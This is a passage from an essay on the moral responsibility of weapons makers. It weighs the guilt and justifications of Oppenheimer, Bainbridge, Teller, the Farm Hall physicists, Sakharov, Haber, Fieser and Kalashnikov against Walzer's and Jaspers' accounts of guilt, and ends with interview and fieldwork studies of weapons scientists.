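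Oppenheimer's remark to Truman that he had blood on his hands is harder to classify. The phrase usually means guilt for a killing, and taken that way, the remark is the nearest he came to admitting a wrong. But eight days later he told his colleagues at Los Alamos that the work had been an "organic necessity", so he may have felt stained by something he did not believe he could have avoided.

In 1965 Oppenheimer said that physicists should feel uneasy about giving up the study of nature "to change the course of human history". The statement resembles a case of dirty hands, since it combines a great cause with an uneasy conscience. But Walzer's politician feels guilty towards the man whose torture he ordered, while Oppenheimer, although he had just mentioned the dead, traced the unease to a change of occupation.

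Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist in charge of the Trinity test, came closer to Walzer's idea, because he defended the purpose of the work and still accepted blame for it. After the explosion he told Oppenheimer, "Now we are all sons of bitches." Twenty years later he wrote to Oppenheimer to explain the remark, and *Trinity at 70* (Wellerstein 2015) prints part of the letter. Bainbridge had meant that they had all worked hard on a weapon to shorten the war, and that posterity would forget this and see only "an unspeakable weapon by unfeeling people". He had also meant that the weapon was terrible and that those who contributed to it "must share in any condemnation". Oppenheimer replied in 1966 that they did not have to explain the words to anyone.

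The "now" in Bainbridge's remark is important because he would have had much less cause to say it if the bomb had fizzled that morning, even though the same people would have done the same work for the same reasons. He was not expressing regret for deaths, since the bomb had not yet killed anyone.

Teller had written to Szilard earlier that month that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience". Like Walzer's politician with dirty hands, he admitted guilt, but the politician acts for the sake of other people, and Teller said he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He was closer to admitting an ordinary wrong that he meant to go on committing. His guilt was also no reason to stay silent, since a protest could have been worth making for the sake of people in Japan, even if it did not clear his conscience.

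In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that the United States owed the Japanese an attempt to negotiate before it used the bomb. On that view the attack on Hiroshima was simply wrong, not a case of doing right with dirty hands. Those who recommended it did an ordinary wrong, though what they did not know may partly excuse them. The early work on the bomb, when the enemy was Hitler, would be a better candidate for dirty hands.

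The idea also applies more naturally to the person who decides than to an adviser. Truman insisted that the decision was his, but in the stories about Oppenheimer he shows no guilt and despises it in Oppenheimer. He may have felt more than he showed. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary on 10 August 1945 that the president had stopped the atomic bombing because he hated the thought of killing "all those kids".

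### Whether a profession can be guilty

The physicists at Cornell objected partly because Oppenheimer had confessed on their behalf. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers had just dealt with a much larger version of this problem in lectures published as *The Question of German Guilt* (1946). He asked what it could mean to call the Germans guilty of Nazi crimes, and he distinguished four kinds of guilt by who has the right to judge each.

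| Kind of guilt | What it is for | Who may judge |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Breaking the law | A court |
| Political | Being a citizen of a state that did wrong | The victors, who may demand reparations |
| Moral | One's own acts, including those done under orders | One's own conscience, and friends who care about one |
| Metaphysical | Failing to do all one could when others suffered wrong | God |

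Jaspers thought only political guilt could belong to a whole people. It made every German liable for the damage, including those who had opposed Hitler, but it did not make them criminals or bad people.

None of the four kinds of guilt falls on physicists as a group in the special way Oppenheimer described. No court has tried any of them for the bomb. In 1963 a Tokyo court found that the bombings had broken international law, but it was judging the actions of the United States. If Americans were politically guilty, physicists shared that guilt with other Americans. Moral guilt belongs to individuals, so Oppenheimer could examine his own conscience but could not confess for Ernest Lawrence, who reportedly retorted that physics had never caused him to know sin. Metaphysical guilt is the closest to what Oppenheimer called sin, because it does not require a definite offence. But it comes from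 what people owe one another as human beings, so physicists have no more of it than anyone else who knew and did nothing.

Jaspers may have been too reluctant to blame groups. Some groups can make decisions, and it seems fair to blame those as groups. In 1940 American physicists and journal editors agreed to hold back papers on fission, which shows that the profession could act together. But the government, not the profession, decided to build the bomb, and it recruited physicists one at a time.

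Jaspers also allowed that people can feel implicated in what their own group has done, much as a man feels ashamed when his brother commits a crime. He took this feeling seriously as a reason to help put things right, though he did not regard it as guilt. This is probably the best way to understand the feeling of a physicist who was troubled by the bomb but had nothing to do with it. Oppenheimer, however, had directed Los Alamos, and by speaking as one troubled member of a profession he made his own part look smaller than it was.

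### Confession and conduct

What we can fairly ask of people who confess depends on what they mean. If they admit a wrong, they should stop doing it and try to make amends. If they mean that they did right with dirty hands, they need not stop, but they should be willing to accept some penalty. Walzer admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus who accept execution for a killing they believe was just, though he admitted that no court exists for politicians in that position. If they feel agent-regret, they will usually want to do something for the people they harmed, as the lorry driver might for the child's parents even if his insurers have paid.

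When Oppenheimer said that physicists had known sin, he was advising the government on its atomic arsenal, and two years later his committee recommended producing more material for bombs. He probably did not mean that making atomic weapons was wrong. This is also the kinder reading, because if he did mean that, his advisory work was very bad behaviour. The Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance in 1954, but not as punishment for Hiroshima.

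Confessing without changing anything can be another way for a scientist to distance himself from what he did. He seems to accept responsibility, but he describes it so broadly that nobody can hold him to anything, and the audience thinks about his suffering instead of the victims'. Parts of Oppenheimer's 1947 lecture work like this. But silence is not obviously better. Lawrence confessed nothing and also kept working on weapons. A scientist who admits he is troubled at least gives other people grounds to ask what he will do about it.

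A scientist's scruples alone did little to predict whether he would work on weapons. Oppenheimer told Cahn that one man had begged on principle not to come to Los Alamos, and that the authorities had brought him anyway because he was in uniform. This was evidently Norris Bradbury, who became the laboratory's director in 1945 and still held the post when Oppenheimer told the story.

Others did act differently afterwards. William Higinbotham, an electronics specialist at Los Alamos, wrote to his mother after the bombing that he was "not a bit proud of the job we have done". By the end of August 1945 he was leading a new association of Los Alamos scientists that aimed to tell the public about the weapon, according to extracts from Robert Jungk's history in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Historical Objections from Scientists Working on the First Bomb*. About a hundred researchers joined at once.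 Bainbridge also became deeply committed to controlling nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Oppenheimer did less for the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki than his words might suggest. He never visited Hiroshima. In Osaka in September 1960, a young American whose family lived in Hiroshima handed him an invitation to the city and assured him he would be welcome. Laird (2023) writes in *Oppenheimer's visit to Japan* that Oppenheimer politely declined on his hosts' advice, though a local newspaper reported him as saying that he would have liked to go quietly.

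Oppenheimer may have apologised in private. A group of peace campaigners from Hiroshima and Nagasaki toured the United States in 1964, and their itinerary lists a private meeting with him on 5 June. In a 2015 video, the group's interpreter, Yoko Teichler, said that tears ran down his cheeks as he apologised profusely to Naomi Shono, a physicist in the group (Morita, 2024, *Oppenheimer tearfully apologized to Hiroshima atomic bomb survivors*). This is one person's memory after half a century, and Jiji Press' *Oppenheimer Apologized to Hibakusha A-Bomb Survivors* notes that there is no record of a formal apology. Even if she remembered correctly, the apology does not settle whether he thought he had done wrong, because Williams's blameless driver would apologise to the parents too. But an apology to someone from Hiroshima, with no reporters present, would be harder to dismiss as a claim to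 credit than anything he said in public.

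## Weapons makers in other countries and fields

Bethe and Oppenheimer built weapons for an elected government at war with Nazi Germany and Japan, so it is easy to sympathise with their reasons. That sympathy makes the reasons harder to judge, because a reader may be responding to the cause more than to the argument. Scientists in Germany and the Soviet Union gave several of the same reasons for their own nuclear work, and so did the inventors of poison gas, napalm and the AK-47 rifle.

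### What the Germans said about their failure

Hahn told the other prisoners at Farm Hall about Hiroshima at dinner on 6 August 1945, and at first they refused to believe it. *Bomb Apologetics*, by Bernstein and Cassidy, quotes Heisenberg's guess that "some dilettante in America" was bluffing. The nine o'clock news convinced everyone, and they began to discuss why Germany had no bomb.

Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. By that he seems to have meant nerve rather than conscience. Weizsäcker then gave a more flattering reason for their failure, that the physicists "didn't want to do it, on principle". He said they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win the war. Hahn answered, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed."

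Others were less thankful. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project since late 1943, went to his bedroom and sobbed. When Hahn asked whether he was depressed because the Americans had done it better, Gerlach said yes. Erich Bagge told a colleague that Weizsäcker's claim was "absurd" and might be true of Weizsäcker "but not for all of us".

Weizsäcker's own account varied. In the transcript from German History in Documents and Images, he also says that they were all convinced nobody could finish a bomb during the war, that with an earlier start they might have had one by the winter of 1944–45, and that if they had tried as hard as the Americans, Allied bombers would have destroyed the factories. The next day he said history would record that the Germans had peacefully developed a working "engine", or reactor, under Hitler, while the Americans and the English had developed "this ghastly weapon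 of war". But no German reactor had ever sustained a chain reaction.

The physicist Max von Laue, the only prisoner who had done no uranium research, left two accounts of these conversations. In a letter to his son on 7 August, quoted in Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, he wrote that Germany could never have spared the people or the money, that nobody had expected a bomb soon, and that "basically none of us wanted to place such a weapon into Hitler's hands". But in 1959 he told the publisher Paul Rosbaud that the prisoners had worked out a *Lesart*, or version of events, in table conversations led by Weizsäcker. He added, "I did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view."

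The two letters are hard to reconcile. Laue wrote the first within a day, so it is better evidence of what people were saying that week. But he had not joined the project and was repeating other men's account of it, so neither letter can show why the project failed.

### Whether moral restraint played any part

Most historians think moral restraint had no part in Germany's failure to build a bomb. According to the historian Mark Walker, as cited in Physics World's *Werner Heisenberg*, the German army lost interest in 1942 because a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The scientists had already told the army that a bomb might be possible. In December 1939 Heisenberg reported that uranium might make an explosive far more powerful than any existing one. In 1940 Weizsäcker suggested to the army's weapons bureau that a reactor could produce a new element for use in bombs. Bernstein and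 Cassidy ask why he volunteered the idea if he objected to a bomb on principle.

Heisenberg's remarks about the physics also count against the view that he deliberately denied Hitler the bomb, which the journalist Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). On the evening of 6 August he told Hahn that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and then estimated about a ton, which was far too much. Bernstein and Cassidy think the idea that he understood more than he told Hahn is absurd. That seems right, since he had no obvious reason to deceive a friend in private after the war in Europe was over.

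Even Heisenberg's defenders mostly concede that moral objections do not explain Germany's failure to build a bomb. Gottstein, a physicist who discussed the war with him, writes that the failure "had nothing to do with 'moral scruples'", and that Heisenberg was relieved not to have to choose between building a bomb for Hitler and risking his life by refusing. In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk popularised the story that German physicists had refused to build one. He later called his book an example of wishful thinking, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022). Weizsäcker never gave up the story, and in 1993 he said that the published Farm Hall transcripts confirmed everything the prisoners had said in public.

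The transcripts contain only the passages British officers thought useful, and nearly all of these survive only in English translation. Nobody can now tell from Weizsäcker's voice whether he was making a serious claim or trying out an idea on tired and frightened colleagues. But the transcripts show that the men who knew the project best disagreed with him at once.

Weizsäcker was claiming credit for a refusal rather than offering an excuse. His claim is much weaker than Rotblat's, because Rotblat left a project that was going well, whereas the Germans had already concluded that theirs could not produce a bomb in time. Some of them were probably glad of that. Heisenberg said that "at the bottom of my heart" he was pleased to be working on a reactor. But being glad to escape the decision doesn't mean they had made the right one.

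The Americans' best argument was that they were fighting Hitler, which the German scientists could not say. Heisenberg recognized this, telling Hahn that the matter was different for British and American scientists because they considered Hitler a criminal. Gerlach could appeal only to patriotism, and he told his colleagues that if Germany had won the war with such a weapon, "Germany would have been in the right". The Germans could plead danger more plausibly than anyone at Los Alamos, since a man could be killed for refusing an order in wartime Germany, but they hardly needed that excuse because nobody was ordering them to build a bomb after 1942.

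### Sakharov and the balance of power

Andrei Sakharov turned down invitations to join the Soviet atomic project in 1946 and 1947. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* explains that he did not want to leave fundamental physics or his teacher, Igor Tamm. In June 1948 the government assigned Tamm to study the hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov, who was 27, went with him.

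In his memoirs Sakharov wrote that he had "no real choice in the matter", which is believable of someone working under Stalin. But the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes his next remark, that the energy and "total absorption" he brought to the work were his own. He is a real example of the kind of person Frankfurt imagined, who could not have avoided the work but did it for his own reasons. He enjoyed the physics, but he said his main reason was an "inner certainty" that the work was indispensable. In an autobiographical essay in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that he had no doubt a Soviet superweapon was vital for his country and for the world's balance of power.

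On this view, a physicist on the weaker side makes war less likely by helping his government catch up, because neither side will dare to use a weapon that both have.

Sakharov's argument was stronger in one respect than Bethe's for going to Los Alamos, because the United States had atomic bombs in 1948 and had already used two on cities, while the German bomb Bethe feared did not exist. But as a reason for building a *hydrogen* bomb, Sakharov's argument was no stronger than Bethe's in 1952, because in 1948 the Americans had no hydrogen bomb and had not yet decided to rush one.

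Sakharov was also building the weapon for Stalin, and prisoners under the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria did much of the construction. Sakharov knew a good deal about Stalin's crimes but still mourned his death in 1953. Looking back, he thought he had been "creating an illusory world to justify myself" because he had already given so much to the cause, and few American weapons scientists examined their own reasons so severely.

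Someone can want a balance of power without believing that his own government is good. The argument therefore suited Sakharov, but it suited his opponents equally well, and he described his views in the 1940s and 1950s as "practically a mirror image" of Teller's. If the argument is sound, physicists in both countries should keep working and neither group has a reason to stop first, though it justifies at most matching the other side.

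### The test of November 1955

In November 1955 a Soviet bomber dropped a three-megaton hydrogen bomb that its designers had set to explode at half strength. *Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014) treats the test as the moment Sakharov began to change. Sakharov writes in his memoirs that the blast killed a soldier in a trench and a small girl in a shelter. At the banquet that evening he proposed a toast, hoping that their bombs would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the senior officer present, replied with a bawdy joke about an old man praying for strength, whose wife tells him that she will take care of the aim. Nedelin meant that the scientists should make the weapon strong and leave its use to others.

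Teller had recommended the same division of labour to American physicists in 1950 and seems to have taken some comfort in it, but it alarmed Sakharov. In his memoirs, quoted by sakharov.space, Sakharov wrote that he and his colleagues had made the most terrible weapon in history, "but its use would lie entirely outside our control". Teller could at least say that voters would judge the people who made the decision, but Soviet citizens had no such power.

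### Counting the victims of fallout

In 1957 the head of the Soviet project, Igor Kurchatov, asked Sakharov for an article attacking American plans for a "clean" hydrogen bomb that would leave little fallout. Sakharov went beyond propaganda and worked out how many people any large bomb would harm, including a Soviet one.

Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, began with the neutrons that every nuclear explosion releases. They turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, which enters people's bodies and goes on decaying for thousands of years. He calculated that a one-megaton explosion would eventually give each person a tiny dose, about 0.00075 of a roentgen. He assumed that three people in 10,000 would suffer cancer, hereditary disease or other serious harm for each roentgen received, and that the world's population would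 average 30 billion over the period:

30,000,000,000 × 0.00075 × 0.0003 = 6,750 victims

Sakharov's own estimate was 6,600 victims per megaton. Counting other radioactive substances raised it to about 10,000, or 500,000 in total for the roughly 50 megatons that countries had already exploded.

Sakharov's estimate depends on his assumption that harm is proportional to dose, with no safe level. Scientists still dispute this for very small doses, and nobody can know how many people will be alive in 5,000 years. But when the physicist Frank von Hippel checked the estimate in 1990, he found that Sakharov had put the dose somewhat too high and the risk somewhat too low, so the total agreed well with newer figures.

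Defenders of nuclear testing said that cars also kill people. Sakharov replied that cars improve people's lives and cause deaths only when someone is careless, and that the law can then hold that person responsible. But every nuclear test causes deaths, he argued. Nobody can be punished for them, because nobody can prove which cancers the test caused, and most of the victims have not been born. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a harm stops mattering once it is spread thinly enough. Glover makes a similar point with his story of bandits who each take one bean from every bowl.

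### From adviser to dissident

In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his atomic scientists that nuclear tests would resume after a pause of nearly three years. Sakharov passed him a note warning that resuming them would damage the disarmament talks. Khrushchev put the note in his pocket. In a speech at dinner afterwards, he said that Sakharov was a good scientist but should leave foreign policy to the specialists.

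Sakharov then did as he was told, and his team developed the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested on 30 October 1961. By his own estimate of 10,000 victims per megaton, it would eventually harm about half a million people. This is the hardest part of his record to defend, because he had published that estimate three years earlier and had told Khrushchev that the tests were a mistake, and because a balance of power did not require a bomb of that size.

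Afterwards Sakharov even thought of putting such a bomb on a giant torpedo to destroy ports. He mentioned it to a rear admiral, who was disgusted by the idea of mass killing, and Sakharov felt ashamed and dropped it. The episode is better evidence of Sakharov's conscience than of Soviet plans. The American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* warns that the story appears only in his memoirs, and that Stalin had endorsed a similar torpedo in 1952.

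The next year he tried for weeks to stop a powerful test that he considered technically useless. He threatened to resign, and the minister replied, "We're not holding you by the throat." The test went ahead, and according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, he put his face down on the table and wept. He concluded that "you can't sit on two chairs".

Yet Sakharov stayed for several more years, partly because he thought his presence might be decisive in some future crisis. Bethe gave much the same reason for returning to Los Alamos, and both men could cite the 1963 test ban treaty in support. The institute credits Sakharov with persuading Soviet leaders to accept a ban that left out underground tests. Sakharov's own account is more modest and probably safer to rely on. He said only that his suggestion may have helped, and noted that Eisenhower had proposed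 something similar earlier. *Patriotic Work*, in the London Review of Books, more harshly describes him as "blindly and obsessively absorbed" in weapons work for twenty years.

In 1968 Sakharov wrote an essay arguing that the Soviet and Western systems had to grow closer, disarm and become more democratic for humanity to survive. In Time's *Sakharov*, he says that his part in developing the hydrogen bomb made him feel more personally responsible for speaking out. After the essay appeared abroad, the government removed him from secret work, and he spent much of the rest of his life defending political prisoners.

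Even after he became a dissident, Sakharov continued to think that his work on the bomb had been necessary, and he did not share Oppenheimer's view that physicists had known sin. But he became less certain that this work had kept the peace. He wrote that the balance of terror might have helped to prevent a third world war, "but I am not at all sure of this".

### Haber's defence of gas

The chemist Fritz Haber had much less doubt. He was already famous for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Early in the First World War, he proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders so the wind would carry it into enemy trenches. On 22 April 1915, German troops under his technical supervision released about 150 tonnes near Ypres, Belgium. Estimates of the number killed range from about a thousand to five thousand.

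Hahn recalls in his autobiography, *My Life*, that when Haber recruited him for this work, Hahn objected that gas would violate the Hague Convention. Haber replied that the French had already used rifle ammunition filled with gas, and that gas would save countless lives if it ended the war sooner. In June 1945, the Scientific Panel also gave saving lives as a reason for using the atomic bomb, and Bethe was still giving that reason fifty years later.

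The hope of shortening the war was a weaker reason in Haber's case than in that of the atomic bomb. Japan surrendered within days of Nagasaki, though historians dispute how much the bombs had to do with it. The chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915 opened a wide gap in the Allied line, but the German army had too few reserves ready to use it. The British released chlorine of their own at Loos that September, and the war lasted another three years. Haber blamed the generals for treating the first attack as an experiment. He may have been right, but he should have expected countries with good chemists to copy a simple weapon quickly. In 1945 a committee led by James Franck, who had served in Haber's gas unit, made a similar point about the atomic bomb when it warned that the American lead would not last.

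Haber's case was stronger in one way, because he meant his gas for soldiers in trenches, whereas the atomic bombs destroyed cities. After the war he also argued that gas was no crueller than flying pieces of metal, and a smaller proportion of gassed soldiers did die than of soldiers hit by bullets and shells. But his argument is weakened by the fact that armies used gas in addition to shells, not instead of them, often to drive men out of shelter so that shells could hit them.

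Haber believed that a scientist belongs to his country in wartime. He helped to organise the gas troops and went to the front himself, and he did not say that other people had decided how to use his weapon. He was more directly responsible than most of the physicists at Los Alamos, but also less evasive. His wife, the chemist Clara Immerwahr, shot herself ten days after the attack at Ypres. No letter of hers explaining her suicide survives, though many writers have called it a protest against gas.

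Haber never publicly regretted the work, and he secretly went on helping with chemical weapons in the 1920s. In 1933 Haber, who came from a Jewish family, resigned rather than dismiss Jewish colleagues under the new Nazi laws. He died in exile the next year. His institute had also worked on cyanide gas as an insecticide, and the SS later used a product of that research, Zyklon B, to murder people, including some of his relatives, in the death camps. He could not have foreseen this, so it would be unfair to blame him. But the case supports Forge's point that a designer has no control over a design once the original reason for it has gone.

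### Fieser and napalm

Louis Fieser, an organic chemist at Harvard, led the group that developed napalm in 1942. Napalm is petrol thickened into a gel that sticks to whatever it hits and burns for longer. American bombers used it against Japanese cities, and the raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly as many people as the atomic bomb killed on the day it was dropped on Hiroshima.

Hardly anyone asked Fieser to justify his work on napalm until the Vietnam War, when photographs of burned civilians made the weapon notorious. Dow Chemical made napalm for the government, and in October 1967 Harvard students trapped one of its recruiters in a building of Fieser's department. Fieser told reporters that he had "no right to judge the morality of napalm" just because he had invented it. He distinguished developing a weapon from using it, compared himself to the maker of the rifle that killed President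 Kennedy, and said he would do the work again to defend the country.

Teller had made the same argument to Szilard, but Fieser was in one way better placed to make it, because his weapon, napalm, was no longer a secret. By 1967 anyone who owned a television could form an opinion about it, and voters could reject politicians who used it.

Fieser's reasoning has the same gap as Teller's, however, because he still had the same right to judge as any other citizen, a right the students outside his laboratory were exercising. The comparison with the rifle is also poor, because Fieser developed napalm for the government that dropped it, while the rifle's maker did not design it for Kennedy's killer.

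His defense was stronger for the use of napalm in Vietnam than for its use on Tokyo. In 1942 he could not have known how an American government would use it in Vietnam 25 years later. But he was working on incendiary bombs during a war in which both sides were already bombing cities, and in 1943 the army tested napalm on copies of German and Japanese workers' houses. Anyone who knew of those tests could foresee that napalm would be dropped on houses with people inside.

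### Kalashnikov's question

Mikhail Kalashnikov, a Soviet tank commander, began designing guns in hospital after a German shell wounded him in 1941. He often said that the Germans had made him a gun designer and that he would rather have made farm machinery. He finished his best-known rifle, the AK-47, in 1947, two years after Germany surrendered. Like the scientists at Los Alamos, he started because of the war with Germany, but that does not explain why he continued after Germany's defeat. In 2009, according to NDTV (2014), he said the rifle had been meant mainly to defend his country's borders.

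The AK-47 was cheap and reliable, and it spread to armies, guerrillas and criminals worldwide. In 2007 its designer, Mikhail Kalashnikov, told the Associated Press, "I sleep well," and said that politicians were to blame for failing to reach agreement and resorting to violence. According to Fox News, he had repeatedly denied any blame for what other people did with the AK-47. He was proud of the gun but regretted that criminals and child soldiers used it.

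This defence was stronger for a rifle than for a hydrogen bomb. A soldier can aim a rifle at another soldier, so its designer can fairly distinguish proper use from misuse, whereas Bethe thought in 1950 that nobody could use a hydrogen bomb without slaughtering civilians. Kalashnikov was also easier to replace than Bethe, because he had won a competition against other Soviet designers and the army would have adopted some automatic rifle without him. But governments have kept control of their nuclear weapons, while tens of millions of Kalashnikov rifles have passed from hand to hand. Their designer could hardly have expected this in 1947, but he went on improving the rifle for decades after their spread became obvious.

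Near the end of his life, Kalashnikov wrote to Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, that his "spiritual pain is unbearable". He asked whether he, an Orthodox Christian, was guilty of people's deaths if his rifle had killed them, "even if they were enemies". WGBH (2014) dates the letter to May 2012, and HuffPost (2014) to the April before he died, which would be 2013. The later date must be right if the text in Interfax's *Patriarch tells Kalashnikov he is not responsible for deaths of people killed* (2014) is accurate, because he gives his age there as 93, and he turned 93 in November 2012.

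The newspaper *Izvestia* published the letter after his death. A church spokesman said the patriarch had received it, but Millennium Post's *Kalashnikov was not unaffected by deaths from rifle* (2014) notes that nobody could independently confirm it was genuine. It was typed, with a shaky signature, and his daughter thought a priest had helped him write it, so the wording may not be entirely his. He had joined the church at 91, so it is at least believable that he was asking such questions.

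The patriarch answered that "ill-intentioned people" who used the weapon to harm others were responsible, not its inventor. This was kind, but Kalashnikov had been saying the same thing for years, and it did not answer his letter, in which he had also asked about enemies. Those included people whom Soviet soldiers shot while using the rifle exactly as he intended. Misuse by politicians or criminals does not explain those deaths. He could defend them only by showing that the killing was justified, and he was no longer sure that it was.

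His letter is also more personal than Oppenheimer's 1947 lecture, because he wrote about himself and the people his rifle had killed. But he asked whether he was guilty without saying that he was, so the letter falls short of a confession.

| Person | Weapon | Main reason given | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weizsäcker | German uranium research | The physicists had not wanted to succeed. | None. He said in 1993 that the transcripts confirmed it. |
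| Sakharov | Soviet hydrogen bomb | The world needed a balance of power. | Opposed tests from the late 1950s, became a dissident, and came to doubt that the balance had kept the peace. |
| Haber | Poison gas | Gas would shorten the war and was no crueller than shells. | No public regret. |
| Fieser | Napalm | An inventor has no special right to judge how people use his invention. | Still said during the Vietnam War that he would do the work again. |
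| Kalashnikov | AK-47 rifle | He made it to defend his country, and politicians were to blame for the deaths. | Asked the patriarch whether he was guilty. |

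## Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

Kalashnikov told reporters for years that he slept well, then wrote to the patriarch that his pain was unbearable. Weapons makers do not always give their real reasons. A physicist who says he built a bomb because he feared Hitler may have built it because the problem fascinated him, and thought of Hitler only when somebody asked. His motive doesn't affect whether building the bomb was right, since an argument can be sound even if nobody had it in mind. But a reason he thought of afterwards cannot explain why he built it.

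### "Technically sweet"

Oppenheimer first used the phrase "technically sweet" on 13 April 1954, the second day of his security hearing. His own lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, was questioning him, so he was not trapped into saying it. In the transcript edited by Polenberg, he was explaining why the General Advisory Committee had opposed the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, when the only known design was a poor one. He said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, which he did not think anybody had opposed making. He could not imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951, though he was not at all sure the other members would agree.

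Three days later Gordon Gray, the chairman of the hearing board, asked whether moral scruples should have mattered as much in 1942 as in 1949. Oppenheimer said yes. Gray asked when he had developed his strong convictions about the hydrogen bomb, and he answered that it was when he saw "that we would tend to use any weapon we had". Gray then suggested that Oppenheimer's concern must have grown as the bomb became more practicable. Oppenheimer said the opposite was true, at least of his concern about developing it. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" and said one could argue against wanting it. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb afterwards.

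If he meant this literally, it casts doubt on his stated moral reasons. In 1949 he had signed a statement that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide. An elegant design would kill just as many people as a clumsy one. He had also testified on 13 April that the committee objected because "we did not like the weapon", not because its members thought it impossible. If that was the reason, finding a way to make the bomb should not have removed the objection.

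However, Oppenheimer had a motive for putting it this way. The government was accusing him of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, and it helped his defense to say that nobody could have resisted the later design. Bethe told the same hearing that his attitude in 1949 might have been different if the new design had existed then, because once a hydrogen bomb was possible he thought the United States should have it first. The discovery that made the problem attractive also made a Soviet bomb more likely, so we cannot tell from the timing alone whether technical interest or fear of a Soviet bomb moved a physicist. Still, Oppenheimer called the design sweet rather than dangerous, which suggests that its technical appeal mattered to him.

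He was roughly right that nobody at Los Alamos had opposed making the atomic bomb, at least in 1943. But physicists who objected, such as Born and Meitner, had not gone there.

### "The great time of their lives"

Many veterans remembered Los Alamos with delight. Bethe wrote that for all its scientists it "was really the great time of their lives", and the English physicist James Tuck called it "a golden time". In his London Review of Books essay, Steven Shapin attributes their enjoyment to famous colleagues, a common cause, interesting problems and unlimited money. Some even thought of the fence as keeping others from joining them.

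Most of these accounts are later recollections, and people often remember their youth as better than it was. Isidor Rabi said that after the Trinity test Oppenheimer walked "like High Noon", but that film came out in 1952, so Rabi was speaking at least seven years later. Better evidence comes from the autumn of 1945, when Oppenheimer left the laboratory. The scientific staff formally thanked him and said they had drawn more satisfaction from the work "than our consciences ought to have allowed us".

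Ted Taylor, who designed fission bombs at Los Alamos after the war, described the same pleasure with fewer other motives. When Richard Rhodes asks him in a Nuclear Museum interview whether the Korean War added to the pressure, Taylor remembers no pressure, only "excitement and anticipation and eagerness" to see how his design would turn out. He had talked about using very large fission bombs against massed Chinese troops, but he thinks this was more a justification for telling people about a weapon he was proud of, the Super Oralloy Bomb, which he also called "my SOB". Bethe gave the Korean War as a reason for returning to weapons work, and this is more believable in his case because he had refused for months before the war began.

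People can enjoy a job and still have a good reason for doing it. Freeman Dyson thought the enjoyment itself was the sin, while Shapin claims that it stopped people from thinking. The hearing testimony supports Shapin. Bethe said he was "unhappy to admit" that he had paid little attention to moral questions during the war, because there was a hard job to do. Oppenheimer testified that the pace changed after Germany surrendered, "but it was upward", and that he had heard very little talk at Los Alamos about whether to use the bomb. He thought the "hotbed" of that discussion was Chicago. The Met Lab there had finished most of its main work by 1945, so its scientists had more time to think. That fits Shapin's explanation, although Chicago also had Szilard and Franck, who would probably have raised objections wherever they worked.

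The work sped up after Germany surrendered, so something other than fear of Germany was driving it by then, probably a mixture of the war with Japan, habit and the wish to see whether the bomb would work. This doesn't show that the fear was feigned in 1943. Bethe could have started on the interesting problems a year earlier, but he stayed away until he believed that a bomb was possible.

### Palevsky's interviews

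According to Ingram Academic's description of Mary Palevsky's book *Atomic Fragments*, both her parents worked on the bomb, and she set out to understand it after they died. The Japan Times' *What is the weight of a fractured atom* (2000) lists her seven main subjects as Bethe, Teller, Rotblat, York, Morrison, Wilson and the philosopher David Hawkins. She asked them why they had built the weapon and how they felt about its use on cities, and she put her own moral objections to them.

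Shapin reports that most of the scientists Palevsky interviewed met each of her objections with a principle they valued just as highly or with a practical constraint. They told her, for example, that a demonstration of the bomb might have failed, or that scientists had no right to dictate to elected leaders. By the end, Palevsky still believed that the bombing was wrong, but she had no clear set of principles to support her belief. This is some evidence that the scientists' reasons were more than excuses, since a determined and well-informed critic could not easily refute them.

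Her interviews cannot show how common any view was. Seven people are too few, and three of them, Rotblat, Wilson and Morrison, had given up weapons work, whereas most physicists went on taking military money. All seven were old men who had answered such questions many times, and Bethe brought written notes. Prepared answers can be honest, but they are evidence of what the men had concluded by the 1990s, and only weak evidence of what they were thinking in 1943.

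### Gusterson at Livermore

One way to avoid the problem of memory is to study people who are still making weapons. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did this at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which had designed nuclear weapons since 1952. He arrived in the autumn of 1987, according to a teaching page from McMaster University. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of his book *Nuclear Rites*, reports that his fieldwork lasted two and a half years. He had been a peace activist, and he became curious after debating a Livermore scientist and liking him.

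Gusterson had no security clearance, so he could get no further into the laboratory than the cafeteria, as he explains in *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, a talk about the research. He knew one person in the town, a weapons scientist's son. The father talked to him for three hours and named five colleagues, who passed him on to others until he had dozens of contacts. He also lodged with laboratory employees in three houses, went to church with them and played in their baseball and basketball leagues.

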